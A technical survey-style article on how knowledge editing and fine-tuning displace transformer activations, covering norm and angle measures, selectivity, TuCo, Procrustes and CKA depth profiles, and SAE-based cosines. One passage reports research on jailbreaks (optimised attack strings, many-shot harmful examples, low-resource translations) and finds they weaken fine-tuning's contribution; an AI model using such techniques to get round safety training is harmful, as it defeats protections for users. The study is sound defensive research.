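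Within a single model, activations on different prompts differ mostly in angle. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared norms over 40 prompts in each of seven models and found them tightly clustered, with a relative spread that shrank roughly as 1/√d. A 2 percent difference in norm adds only 0.0004 of the squared norm to the squared distance between two activations, while a 5.7-degree difference in angle adds 0.01. After thousands of edits, a model's activation norms differ from those of its reference model by more than norms differ across prompts within a single model.

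### After a single edit

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, measured how far one edit moves activations on text that has nothing to do with it. They applied a single edit with each of five methods and ran 100,000 prompts from C4, a large collection of web text, through the model before and after. They recorded the output of each MLP's second matrix, so their numbers describe what one MLP writes and not the whole residual stream. For three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mean lengths of the displacement were:

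| Layer | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 30 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 31 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

Ren and colleagues take the mostly small norms as support for their theory's assumption that one edit is a small perturbation. But from layer 10 to layer 30 the three methods agree to two decimal places, and the largest displacement on any prompt at layer 30 is 23.10 for all three. ROME rewrites a single layer while MEMIT spreads its change over several, so there is no obvious reason for them to move activations on unrelated text by the same amount. MEND works on a different principle, yet on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B its mean at layer 30 is 7.19, the same as AlphaEdit's. Its means at layers 29 and 31 are only 0.46 and 0.70.

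These numbers probably reflect something other than the edits, such as a mismatch between the two recordings. Comparing two runs of the unedited model would show how much the activations move without any edit. The differences between methods may be more informative. If all three methods share a background displacement of 1.24 at layer 5, and ROME's own effect is at right angles to it, that effect would have a length of √(1.28² − 1.24²) ≈ 0.32.

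The mean displacement can be far from what happens on a typical prompt, as the results for WISE, a method that stores edits in additional parameters, show. At layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mean displacement length is 0.13, the standard deviation is 1.71 and the maximum is 45.38. The same mean and standard deviation would result, for example, if activations moved by 22.6 on about 0.6 percent of prompts and didn't move on the rest. For such an edit, it makes more sense to report the median and the share of prompts on which activations move by more than some threshold.

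The study's results for T5-3B, an older model with separate encoder and decoder stacks, illustrate the problem with absolute lengths. One MEND edit moved the output of the last decoder MLP by 3,760 on average, and the inner activation of the MLP one layer earlier by 21.7. Based on the study's singular values, the unedited activations typically vary along their strongest direction by about 26,000 at the first site and 21 at the second. The first displacement is 173 times as long as the second, but it is only 14 percent of the typical variation at its site, while the second is slightly more than the typical variation at its own.

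Ren and colleagues extend this kind of comparison to every direction separately. They find the principal directions of the unedited activations, the perpendicular axes along which these vary most, second most and so on. For each axis, they divide the displacement's component by the typical size of the activations' own component:

R_k = |u_k · δ| / (σ_k / √n)

Here u_k is the k-th axis, n is the number of prompts and σ_k is the singular value for that axis, so σ_k/√n is the root mean square of the centred activations along it. A displacement of 1 along an axis where activations typically vary by 20 gives R = 0.05, while a displacement of 0.1 along an axis where they vary by 0.01 gives R = 10.

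This measure can reveal a change that is small overall but lies in a direction where the reference model's activations barely vary. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest values were along the axes with the least variation, partly because the formula divides by the variation. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 57 million times the smallest, which is more than float32 arithmetic can reliably resolve. A very large R along the last few axes may therefore be a ratio of two values that are mostly rounding error.

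### After thousands of edits

Sequential editing applies one edit after another to the same model. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 successive edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J using ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET, a method related to MEMIT. With every method, the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared weights) kept rising. An update can shrink a matrix's norm, but an update unrelated to the existing weights adds its own squared norm to the matrix's squared norm, by the same expansion as for vectors.

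Although the edited weights grew, the activations shrank. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the models and recorded the residual stream after each layer. In GPT2-XL, where ROME edits layer 17, the average norm was the same as in the unedited model up to that layer. In later layers it was lower than in the unedited model, and it fell further with each additional round of edits. After 2,000 edits, the norm at layer 40 was almost half its original value.

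The displacement ‖δ‖ is at least the difference between the two norms, because the angle term is never negative. An activation that has shrunk to half its original length has therefore moved by at least 50 percent of that length. If it has also turned by 90 degrees, the formula with ρ = 0.5 gives r² = 0.25 + 1, so r is about 112 percent. Calculating the actual displacement therefore requires the angle as well as the norms.

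Gupta and colleagues used classifiers to test whether activations had changed direction. For each pair of layers in the unedited GPT2-XL, they trained a logistic regression, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, to tell which layer an activation came from. They trained each classifier on 800,000 vectors and tested it on 200,000. Accuracy was close to 100 percent for two different layers and 50 percent, or chance, when both groups came from the same layer. When they ran the same classifiers on activations from the edited model, accuracy dropped from the edited layer onwards, and after 2,000 edits classifiers were classifying activations from one layer as coming from another.

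This is good evidence that the activations have left the region they used to occupy, but weaker evidence that they have changed direction, which is how Gupta and colleagues interpret it. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. Halving an activation halves the weighted sum but not the constant, and that alone can move the activation across the decision boundary. Since norms normally grow with depth, a shrunken activation from layer 40 could resemble one from an earlier layer without having changed direction. Rescaling every activation to the same length before training the classifiers would test for direction alone.

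The same group then looked at what each part of the model writes to the stream. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit and MEMIT both change the MLPs of layers 4 to 8. On 30,000 Wikipedia examples, they measured the length of every attention and MLP output and divided each by the sum of all of them:

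share of layer ℓ's MLP = ‖m_ℓ‖ / (‖a₁‖ + ‖m₁‖ + … + ‖a_L‖ + ‖m_L‖)

Layer 8 accounted for 1 percent of the total in the unedited model, 7 percent after the AlphaEdit edits and almost 40 percent after the MEMIT edits. After the MEMIT edits, the edited layers together accounted for 85 percent of the total. The norms of the edited weight matrices doubled under AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold under MEMIT.

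The larger share matters because the final activation is a sum, and as one term gets longer, the sum's direction approaches that of the term. After normalisation, the other layers' contributions have less influence on the output. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues call this "importance hacking". They think it explains how the edits override the model's old answers and why its other abilities decline. Their method, ENCORE, includes a penalty on the size of the weight change, which kept the distribution of shares close to the original after 10,000 edits.

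This kind of share locates an imbalance within the edited model, but measuring how far the stream has moved still requires a comparison with the reference activations. The edited layer's share can rise when other layers write less, even if its own output is the same as before. The share also ignores direction. Two parts that write (3, 4) and (−3, −4) each have a share of 50 percent, but they cancel and leave the stream unchanged.

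### Selectivity

Total movement gives no indication of whether an edit moved the right activations. A good edit produces a large displacement on prompts about the edited fact and a small one on prompts about similar facts that should stay the same. The ratio of the two is the edit's *selectivity*:

selectivity = ‖δ(edited prompt)‖ / mean ‖δ(neighbouring prompts)‖

Suppose edit A moves the edited prompt by 10 and its neighbours by 2, while edit B moves all of them by 20. Edit B causes more total movement, but its selectivity is 1, so the movement isn't specific to the edited fact. Edit A has a selectivity of 10/2 = 5. The neighbours control for anything that affects all prompts alike, including the scale of activations at that layer and any shift that the edit adds to all text.

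At the layer ROME edits, the displacement is Λ · s(x), a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. The length of Λ cancels from the selectivity ratio, which leaves |s| for the edited prompt divided by the average |s| for the neighbours. Doubling the strength of the edit doubles every displacement, so selectivity stays the same. Selectivity depends only on how strongly the neighbours' keys overlap with the edited subject's key, after the correction by the matrix C.

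Selectivity can be misleading when the neighbours barely move, because the denominator is then small. If neighbours move by 0.1 but numerical noise adds a movement of 1, an edit that moves its own prompt by 10 appears to have a selectivity of about 10 instead of 100. Averaging the ratios can also distort the result. Suppose two edits each move their own prompt by 10, but one moves its neighbours by 1 and the other by 10. Their selectivities are 10 and 1, which average 5.5, but dividing the average movements gives only 1.8. The median over many edits is less sensitive to a few tiny denominators. The neighbours must also be prompts whose answers should stay the same after the edit. If the edit moves a person to a new city, the answer to which country they live in may have to change too.

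Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, plotted both quantities for AlphaEdit and for their own method. FisherEdit penalises a change to each weight according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight, estimated from squared gradients on 1,000 exam questions. The researchers were motivated by the finding that AlphaEdit's null-space projection, at its default setting, removes only a few dozen directions, and that switching it off barely changes the results on Llama-3-8B. Most of the protection for other knowledge in AlphaEdit comes from a general penalty on the size of the weight change.

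Yang and colleagues edited Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with requests from EVOKE, a dataset of edits with paraphrases and neighbouring facts. They recorded the last token's activation on each edited prompt and on ten neighbouring prompts, after layers 4 and 8, the first and last edited layers. FisherEdit caused clearly less movement at layer 4, and the gap was smaller at layer 8. They show movement on the edited and neighbouring prompts in a scatter plot but give no ratios. Less movement on neighbouring prompts is desirable in itself, but if movement on the edited prompts falls by the same factor, selectivity hasn't improved.

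The choice of token also limits the result. Like MEMIT, both methods target the last token of the subject, and the edited layer-4 MLP's output there can't reach later tokens until layer 5. Unless the subject ends the prompt, the displacement of the prompt's last token after layer 4 comes entirely from the edited matrix acting on that token's own key. This displacement is a side effect for the edited prompt as well as for its neighbours. To measure selectivity, one would compare the edited prompt with its neighbours at the subject tokens within the edited layers and at the last token in a later layer.

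The two methods score similarly on the behavioural counterpart, which is the share of neighbouring prompts for which the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the edit's new one. On EVOKE, FisherEdit scored 71.1 percent and AlphaEdit 70.1 percent. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit led by 2.4 points in a single run, but the averages over three random orderings of the edits were 73.9 and 73.8 percent.

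## Why displacement tends to grow with depth

### How one layer passes displacement to the next

The earlier split of an MLP's output difference, into the effect of new weights and the effect of a displaced input, also works for a whole layer. Let F(h) be everything the reference model's layer adds to the residual stream, attention and MLP together, and let F′(h) be what the changed model's layer would add given the same input. Adding and subtracting F(h′) gives

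δ_next = δ + [F(h′) − F(h)] + [F′(h′) − F(h′)]

The first term is the inherited displacement. The second is the reprocessed part, the old layer's response to a displaced input. The third is what the changed weights add.

In a one-coordinate example with h = 10 and h′ = 12, the displacement δ is 2. If the reference layer adds 10 percent of its input and the changed layer adds 20 percent, the activations become 11 and 14.4, and the displacement grows to 3.4. The inherited part is 2, the reprocessed part is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and the new part is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Splitting in the other order, as in the MLP formula, attributes 1 to the new weights and 0.4 to the new input. The two splits differ because the weights and input changed together, so the order is a convention and should be reported with the results.

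Since attention reads earlier tokens, h and h′ inside F stand for the activations at all positions up to the current one.

If MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of a model, the displacement below layer 3 is zero by construction, and any nonzero value there is numerical noise. From layer 9 onwards, the third term is zero, but the displacement can keep growing because of the second term. A large displacement at layer 25 therefore does not mean that the layer's weights have changed.

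How much the displacement grows depends on the direction of each layer's response. Suppose every layer responds to the displacement δ at its input with a vector a tenth as long as δ. If the response always points along δ, the displacement after 20 layers is about 6.7 times its original length (1.1²⁰). If the response is always at right angles to δ, the displacement is about 1.1 times its original length, and if the response always points against δ, the displacement shrinks to about 12 percent of that length.

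Full fine-tuning changes every layer, so each layer also adds a new difference. Without reprocessing by later layers, 32 new differences of length 1 add up to a displacement of length 32 if they all point the same way, and about 5.7 if they are at right angles to each other. The displacement grows with depth in both cases, even though every layer adds the same amount.

### Isolating what the changed weights write

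*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures the third term. It runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt and, at each layer, also feeds the layer's input activations, h′, to the corresponding layer of the pretrained model. The pretrained layer's output, F(h′), is the pretraining component. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned layer's output gives the fine-tuning component, F′(h′) − F(h′). Only the fine-tuned model's activations go on to the next layer.

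Let P be the sum of the pretraining components over all layers at the prompt's last token, and T the sum of the fine-tuning components. The fine-tuned model's final activation, before the last normalisation, is then exactly the embedding plus P plus T. The Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, is

TuCo = ‖T‖₁ / (‖P‖₁ + ‖T‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. If P = (6, −3) and T = (1, 2), TuCo is 3/(9 + 3) = 0.25. Because the components are summed before their size is taken, a fine-tuning component of (3, 4) at one layer and (−3, −4) at the next contribute nothing to T, even if the first affected the layers between them and the output.

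Nuti and colleagues prove an upper bound on the displacement of the final activation. The bound depends on β, the largest value of the same ratio when it is computed from the running sums at every depth, over all tokens. It is proportional to β/(1 − β) and to (1 + K)^L, where L is the number of layers and K is the most by which a pretrained layer's output can change per unit of change in its input. The second factor, which comes from reprocessing, is about 21 for 32 layers if K is 0.1 and over 4 billion if K is 1, so the bound may be far too loose to predict the displacement in a real model.

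Rescaling the fine-tuning component gives better evidence that it matters. Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer. In Llama 2 13B, a 25 percent increase raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 percent. TuCo was also lower on web text, which resembles pretraining data, than on chats, which resemble fine-tuning data. The probability that a random chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a random web text prompt (the AUC, where 0.5 is chance) was at least 0.89 in eight of nine models and 0.63 in the ninth.

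They then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. One kind puts an optimised string of characters before the request. This lowered TuCo, and the AUC for distinguishing attacked requests from plain ones was between 0.78 and 1.0 in four of five models. Another kind fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers. In three models, TuCo fell as the number of examples rose, and in Llama 3 8B it fell only up to 13 examples.

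The third kind translates the request into a language with little training data. In Llama 2 13B, TuCo was higher for languages with a larger share of the web. English had the highest TuCo, followed by Japanese and then Hungarian, while Swahili and Malayalam had the lowest. English prompts tended to have higher TuCo than Swahili and Malayalam prompts in all seven models tested (AUC 0.76 to 1.0), but the rest of the order didn't hold in every model. In Gemma 7B, Japanese prompts usually had lower TuCo than Swahili and Malayalam prompts (AUC 0.12).

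Prompts that jailbroke the model also had lower TuCo than prompts that didn't, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.94 in four of six models. Nuti and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work partly by weakening the effect of fine-tuning. However, the test set mixed prompts with and without attack strings. In Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 16.36 percent with an attack string and 0.19 percent without one, so the AUC of 0.83 may largely reflect the presence of the string. TuCo is a ratio, so it can also fall because the pretraining component grew. Comparing ‖T‖₁ and ‖P‖₁ separately would show whether the fine-tuning component shrank or the pretraining component grew.

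The third term and the total displacement can move in opposite directions. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B prompts with more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. A version of the ratio computed from the final activation's displacement fell at first, while TuCo rose. They interpreted this as fine-tuned circuits becoming more active even though the model's next token no longer changed.

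### Procrustes distance and CKA

Studies of depth profiles often use two other measures. Both compare a matrix X of activations from the reference model with a matrix Y from the changed one, where matching rows hold the two models' activations for the same input. Both measures start by centring each matrix, which means subtracting its average row from every row.

*Procrustes distance* then scales each matrix so that its squared entries sum to 1 and finds the rotation or reflection R that brings Y as close to X as possible:

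Δ_P = min over R of ‖X − YR‖_F

It runs from 0, when the two sets of points have the same shape, to √2. *Linear CKA*, short for centred kernel alignment, compares how the inputs relate to each other within each model. It lists the dot products of all pairs of rows of X, does the same for Y, and takes the cosine between the two lists. This works out to

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The corresponding measure of change is 1 − CKA.

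*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks trained from different random starting weights. Such networks have no common axes, so it makes sense to ignore rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes that CKA and Procrustes distance both ignore rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and constant shifts. But a fine-tuned model shares its axes with the reference model. If fine-tuning rotates the activations at layer 10 without adjusting the matrices of layer 11 to match, layer 11 will compute different results, and neither measure will detect the rotation.

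Constant shifts are a bigger problem, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can produce them. If fine-tuning adds (30, 40) to the activation on every input, every displacement vector has length 50. The average row of Y is the average row of X plus (30, 40), so centring removes the shift, and both Δ_P and 1 − CKA are zero. In the earlier identity for squared displacement, centring removes ‖mean δ‖² and keeps only the part that varies between inputs.

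A large Procrustes distance does imply displacement, however. Allowing any rotation and any scaling can only bring the two sets of points closer together, so the actual displacement can't be smaller than what remains after the best possible alignment. Working this out gives

rms(δ − mean δ) / rms(h − mean h) ≥ Δ_P √(1 − Δ_P²/4)

where rms is the root mean square length over inputs. A Procrustes distance of 0.33 therefore means that the varying part of the displacement is at least 0.325 times as long as the typical variation of the reference activations. There is no corresponding upper limit.

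Both measures can also miss changes when there are few inputs. With two inputs, centring leaves two vectors of equal length pointing in opposite directions. A rotation maps any such pair onto any other once they have the same scale, so both measures show no change, whichever models are compared. More inputs reduce the problem, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the usual CKA estimate still overstates similarity in finite samples.

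### The depth profile in 240 fine-tuning runs

Researchers first described the rise with depth in BERT, an early text encoder. Merchant and colleagues reported in 2020 that fine-tuning changed BERT's later layers more than its earlier ones. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) found that the cosine similarity between BERT's original and fine-tuned activations was near 1 in early layers and dropped clearly in the deepest ones.

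Billa tested the pattern much more widely in April 2026, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models were encoder and decoder transformers, a state-space model and a recurrent network. Billa measured Procrustes distance at seven relative depths, from 10 to 100 percent of the layers, on 290 inputs, and fitted a straight line to the seven values. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 standard runs and −0.03 in the other, and CKA gave the same sign each time. Slopes tended to be steeper when the gradients of the training objective, measured before any fine-tuning, differed more from those of the pretraining objective.

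A positive slope doesn't mean that change increases at every layer. Here are four of the profiles, the last of them from a control experiment outside the 190 standard runs:

| Model and objective | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, masked words | .066 | .098 | .113 | .151 | .205 | .243 | .330 | 0.265 |
| GPT-2 medium, next token | .081 | .045 | .049 | .068 | .105 | .147 | .795 | 0.513 |
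| Pythia-160m, SimCSE | .132 | .979 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.14 | .571 | 0.418 |
| Pythia-160m, next token, equal steps | .373 | .805 | .956 | .881 | .767 | .702 | .479 | 0.000 |

Displacement rises steadily with depth in BERT, while in GPT-2 nearly all the increase comes at the last depth. Pythia's third-row profile jumps early, stays high and halves at the end, yet its slope is larger than BERT's because the low first value makes the fitted line steeper. Billa describes the standard profiles as monotonic or nearly so, which doesn't fit this Pythia profile.

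The choice of measure also affects how concentrated the change looks. By CKA, the final depth accounts for 98 percent of the total change in GPT-2 medium and 100 percent in OPT-125m, averaged over objectives. For OPT-125m trained on next-token prediction, the final depth accounts for only 56 percent of the sum of the seven Procrustes distances. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so changes in other directions can barely affect it. The final normalisation may also contribute to the jump at the final depth.

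One set of runs froze the lower half of the layers. In GPT-2 medium trained on next-token prediction, the Procrustes distance was then 0.091 at 10 percent depth and 0.016 at 25 and 40 percent. It was not zero in these frozen layers, presumably because the embeddings were still training. It fell after 10 percent depth probably because the frozen layers add variation of their own, which makes the inherited difference a smaller share of the total. At the last depth, the distance was 0.756, compared with 0.813 when all layers trained at the same learning rate. Most of the late change in this model therefore didn't require changing the lower layers' weights.

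### Equalising the weight updates

One explanation for the rise with depth is that later layers are closer to the training loss and receive larger weight updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step:

ΔW ← ΔW · 0.001 ‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖

Each layer then changes by 0.1 percent of its own weight norm per step, in the same direction as in training. If larger updates to later layers fully explained why displacement grows with depth, that growth should disappear.

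At small scale (up to 350 million parameters), the result depended on how the layers are built. In sequential blocks, the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it. In parallel blocks, both read the same activation and the layer adds their outputs. The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective with sequential blocks (BERT-base, OPT-125m and GPT-2 medium), but in only 2 of 8 with parallel blocks (Pythia-160m and CodeGen-350M). The six parallel combinations counted as failures include one with a slightly positive slope of 0.018, which Billa treats as a success when counting by objective.

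The results also varied with the training objective: in the four decoders, the slope remained in 7 of 8 cases for next-token prediction and a related task, but in only 2 of 8 for contrastive objectives such as SimCSE, which train a model to represent two noisy versions of the same sentence similarly. Billa suggests that almost no gradient reaches these models' early layers during contrastive training, so rescaling amplifies it into mostly random updates. If so, the control itself creates large changes in the early layers, and the loss of the slope provides little evidence about what caused the slope under standard training.

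In many runs, the control changed the total amount of movement as well as the distribution of updates. Billa chose the 0.1 percent to produce about as much total change as standard training, but many of the equal-step runs moved much further. For BERT-base on masked words, the distance at 10 percent depth rose from 0.066 to 0.292, and at the last depth from 0.330 to 0.512. In Pythia-160m's equal-step run on next-token prediction, the slope was zero even though the distance had a large peak in the middle of the network.

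If the slope remains, larger updates in late layers cannot explain the whole rise for that model and objective. This doesn't prove that late layers are intrinsically more open to change, because inheritance and reprocessing can produce a slope even when every layer contributes equally.

The difference between block types did not hold up in larger models. Billa repeated the control on one model of each type, using next-token prediction only:

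| Model | Blocks | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The gap between the sequential and parallel models changes sign between the small and large scales, although Billa describes it as narrowing. The sequential model leads by 0.296 at small scale, and the parallel model leads by 0.166 at large scale. Each model had only one equal-step run, so it's unclear whether size caused the reversal. The standard slopes are steadier and were positive in all 12 runs on larger OPT and Pythia models, although the runs on models with 2.7 billion parameters or more used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

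### Why other studies find different profiles

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) ran biomedical articles through medical and instruction-tuned models from three families and compared them with the models they came from. The differences were small in all three families and followed no common pattern across depth. In Llama 3, the difference stayed low until it rose sharply in the final layers. In Qwen2.5, it went up and down across depth. In Phi-3.5, it spiked early, dropped sharply, rose gradually and dropped again at the end.

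Tanwar and colleagues' measure could account for part of their disagreement with Billa. They recorded which neurons inside each MLP were on, meaning they had a positive activation, and calculated the edit distance between the two models' on/off patterns. This measure has no inherited term, because although a displaced input can switch neurons on or off, the switches at layer 10 aren't carried over and added to those at layer 11. The measure also ignores how much an activation changes, so it counts a move from 0.01 to −0.01 but not one from 0.1 to 5. Edit distance also allows insertions and deletions, which makes little sense for neurons with fixed positions. For example, the patterns 01010101 and 10101010 differ at all eight positions, but their edit distance is only 2.

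The choice of measure probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Billa's profiles differ between model families even under a single measure, with a late jump in GPT-2 and an early one in some Pythia runs. Training also differed, since the medical Llama and Qwen models started from base models, while the medical Phi model started from one that had already been instruction-tuned. Separating these causes would require computing both measures on the same pairs of models, along with the plain displacement δ, which neither study reports.

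Restoring a layer's old weights shows more directly where the weight changes matter. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, did this for small groups of neighbouring layers in fine-tuned models and measured how much the test loss rose. They also used CKA to find where activations change most from one layer to the next before fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this is between layers 8 and 14 of 32. Restoring layers in this region tended to raise the loss most. Across five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the loss after restoring it was between −0.835 and −0.880.

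In that model, the weight changes that matter most for the loss are mostly in the middle of the network, even if the displacement is largest near the output. Reprocessing complicates this test too, because restoring layer 10 changes the input of every layer above it, while restoring layer 30 affects only the last two layers.

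## Measuring direction with two different cosine similarities

Two changes to a model can move an activation equally far in opposite directions, so the length of the displacement alone doesn't show whether the changes have similar effects. Researchers compare directions with cosine similarity, but they apply it to two different pairs of vectors.

The *raw cosine*, cos(h, h′), compares the reference model's activation with the changed model's activation on the same token. It is close to 1 when the two point in almost the same direction. The *displacement cosine*, cos(δ_A, δ_B), compares two displacement vectors, such as those from an edit and a fine-tune of the same reference model. It is close to 1 when both changes moved the activation in almost the same direction.

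Suppose the activation is (10, 0, 0) in the reference model, (10, 1, 0) in an edited copy and (10, 0, 1) in a fine-tuned copy. The raw cosine between either copy and the reference is 0.995, and between the two copies it is 0.990. The displacements from the reference are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the displacement cosine is 0. If the fine-tuned activation is (10, −1, 0) instead, its raw cosine with the reference is still 0.995, but the displacement cosine falls to −1.

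Expanding the dot product of the two changed activations shows why the raw cosine barely reacts:

h′_A · h′_B = ‖h‖² + h · δ_A + h · δ_B + δ_A · δ_B

Only the last term depends on whether the displacements point in the same direction. If each displacement is a tenth as long as h, the magnitude of that term is at most 1 percent of ‖h‖².

The raw cosine can also be low when the displacement cosine is high. If the reference activation is (3, 4) and both copies have moved to (−4, 3), each copy's raw cosine with the reference is 0, and the displacement cosine between the copies is 1.

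### Four fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured raw cosines in Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned Google model with 26 layers and 1,152 coordinates per activation vector. Four full fine-tunes started from this model, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools in a fixed format. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50.

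Every 400 examples, Chopra ran held-out texts from the same task through the model and compared its activations at layers 7, 13 and 22 with those from before training. Each task had 100 held-out texts, except tool calling, which had 13. Chopra computed the cosine for each token, then averaged within each text and across texts.

Chopra also compared the activations after passing them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the corresponding feature directions. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for the Gemma 3 models, and stayed fixed throughout. At the end of training, with 262,144 features per SAE, the cosines were:

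| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 13 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE, layer 7 | SAE, layer 13 | SAE, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.900, 0.847 and 0.509 as the SAE cosines for MultiNLI, without explaining the difference.)

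Chopra describes the raw activations as largely undisturbed and the SAE features as substantially altered. But a raw cosine of 0.96 is not a small change. By the identity that splits a displacement into length and angle, two activations of equal norm are

r = √(2 (1 − cos θ))

apart, relative to that norm. A cosine of 0.96 gives √0.08, so the displacement is 28 percent as long as the activation, and 0.996 gives 9 percent. Unequal norms can't make it much shorter, because the shortest displacement that turns an activation by an angle θ has relative length sin θ, which is also 28 and 9 percent here. For comparison, the rounding noise that Khatri measured in the larger Gemma-3-4B was about 0.5 percent of the activation's norm, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.99999.

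The cosines are averages over tokens, so the 28 percent is a root mean square. Every token may have moved by 28 percent, or one token in ten may have moved by 89 percent (a cosine of 0.6) while the rest did not move.

Much of the movement came early in training. On MultiNLI, the raw cosine at layer 22 was already 0.971 after 400 examples, a displacement of 24 percent. The remaining 1,600 examples raised the displacement to 28 percent. Over those 1,600 examples, the SAE cosine fell much more than the raw cosine, from 0.740 to 0.557.

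### How much of the SAE divergence is real?

Chopra correctly argues that a change in the SAE's output must reflect a real change in the model, because the SAE is frozen. But the size of the drop doesn't necessarily mean anything, because an SAE doesn't preserve angles and can turn a high raw cosine into a low one in at least three ways.

One reason the two cosine similarities can differ is the activation threshold. These SAEs set a feature to zero whenever its score is below a learned threshold. Suppose two features both have a threshold of 5, and fine-tuning changes their scores from (5.1, 4.9) to (4.9, 5.1). The cosine similarity between the two score vectors is 0.999. After the threshold is applied, the vectors become (5.1, 0) and (0, 5.1), and their cosine similarity is 0.

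Another possible explanation is that the SAE subtracts a learned constant vector from each activation before scoring the features. If this vector is close to the average activation, subtracting it removes much of what kept the raw cosine high. Suppose the part of the activation that varies between tokens is 30 percent as long as the whole activation. A displacement 28 percent as long as the whole is then 94 percent as long as the varying part, and the cosine between the two varying parts is about 0.56. Subtracting the mean could account for a drop from 0.96 to 0.557 even if the thresholds had no effect. The drop would then show that the change is large compared with the differences between tokens.

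The dictionary is also a poorer fit for the new model because its features describe the old model's activations. Chopra cites earlier work showing that pretrained SAEs can reconstruct activations badly after fine-tuning. SAEs miss a good deal even on the model they were made for. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs from the original Gemma Scope on Wikipedia text and found that the larger ones reproduced 76 percent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B and 71 percent in Gemma 2 9B, averaged over six layers. The dictionary may miss part of a displacement, or the encoder may spread the displacement over largely unrelated features.

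Nadipalli trained SAEs on activations from both the pretrained and the fine-tuned BERT models, which avoids favouring the pretrained model. However, if each model gets its own dictionary, feature 12 in one may not match feature 12 in the other, so a cosine between their feature values would be meaningless. A single dictionary trained on both models' activations would solve both problems.

The two cosines sometimes rank changes differently, so the SAE cosine isn't simply an exaggerated version of the raw cosine. At layer 22, tool calling changed the direction of activations slightly more than WildJailbreak did by raw cosine (0.976 against 0.980), but much less by SAE cosine (0.873 against 0.707). Safety training on WildJailbreak could have moved activations along directions that matter more to the SAE's features. The difference could also come from the texts, since each task has its own test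 set and tool calling's has only 13 examples.

The best control would be to add a random vector of the same length as δ to each reference activation and run the result through the same SAE. If this also gave a cosine of about 0.56, the low figure for MultiNLI would show only how sensitive the SAE is to a displacement of that size. If it gave 0.9, fine-tuning would be changing the features far more than the length of δ suggests. Chopra reports neither this control nor a comparison of the unchanged model with itself, which would show how many features flip because of rounding alone.

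Chopra then subtracted the mean displacement and found the principal directions of the remainder. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for between 68 percent (GSM8K) and 89 percent (WildJailbreak) of the variance. At layer 22, the top direction accounted for only 17 to 33 percent. This calculation gives the most weight to long displacements, so a few tokens with massive activations could cause much of the concentration at layer 7.

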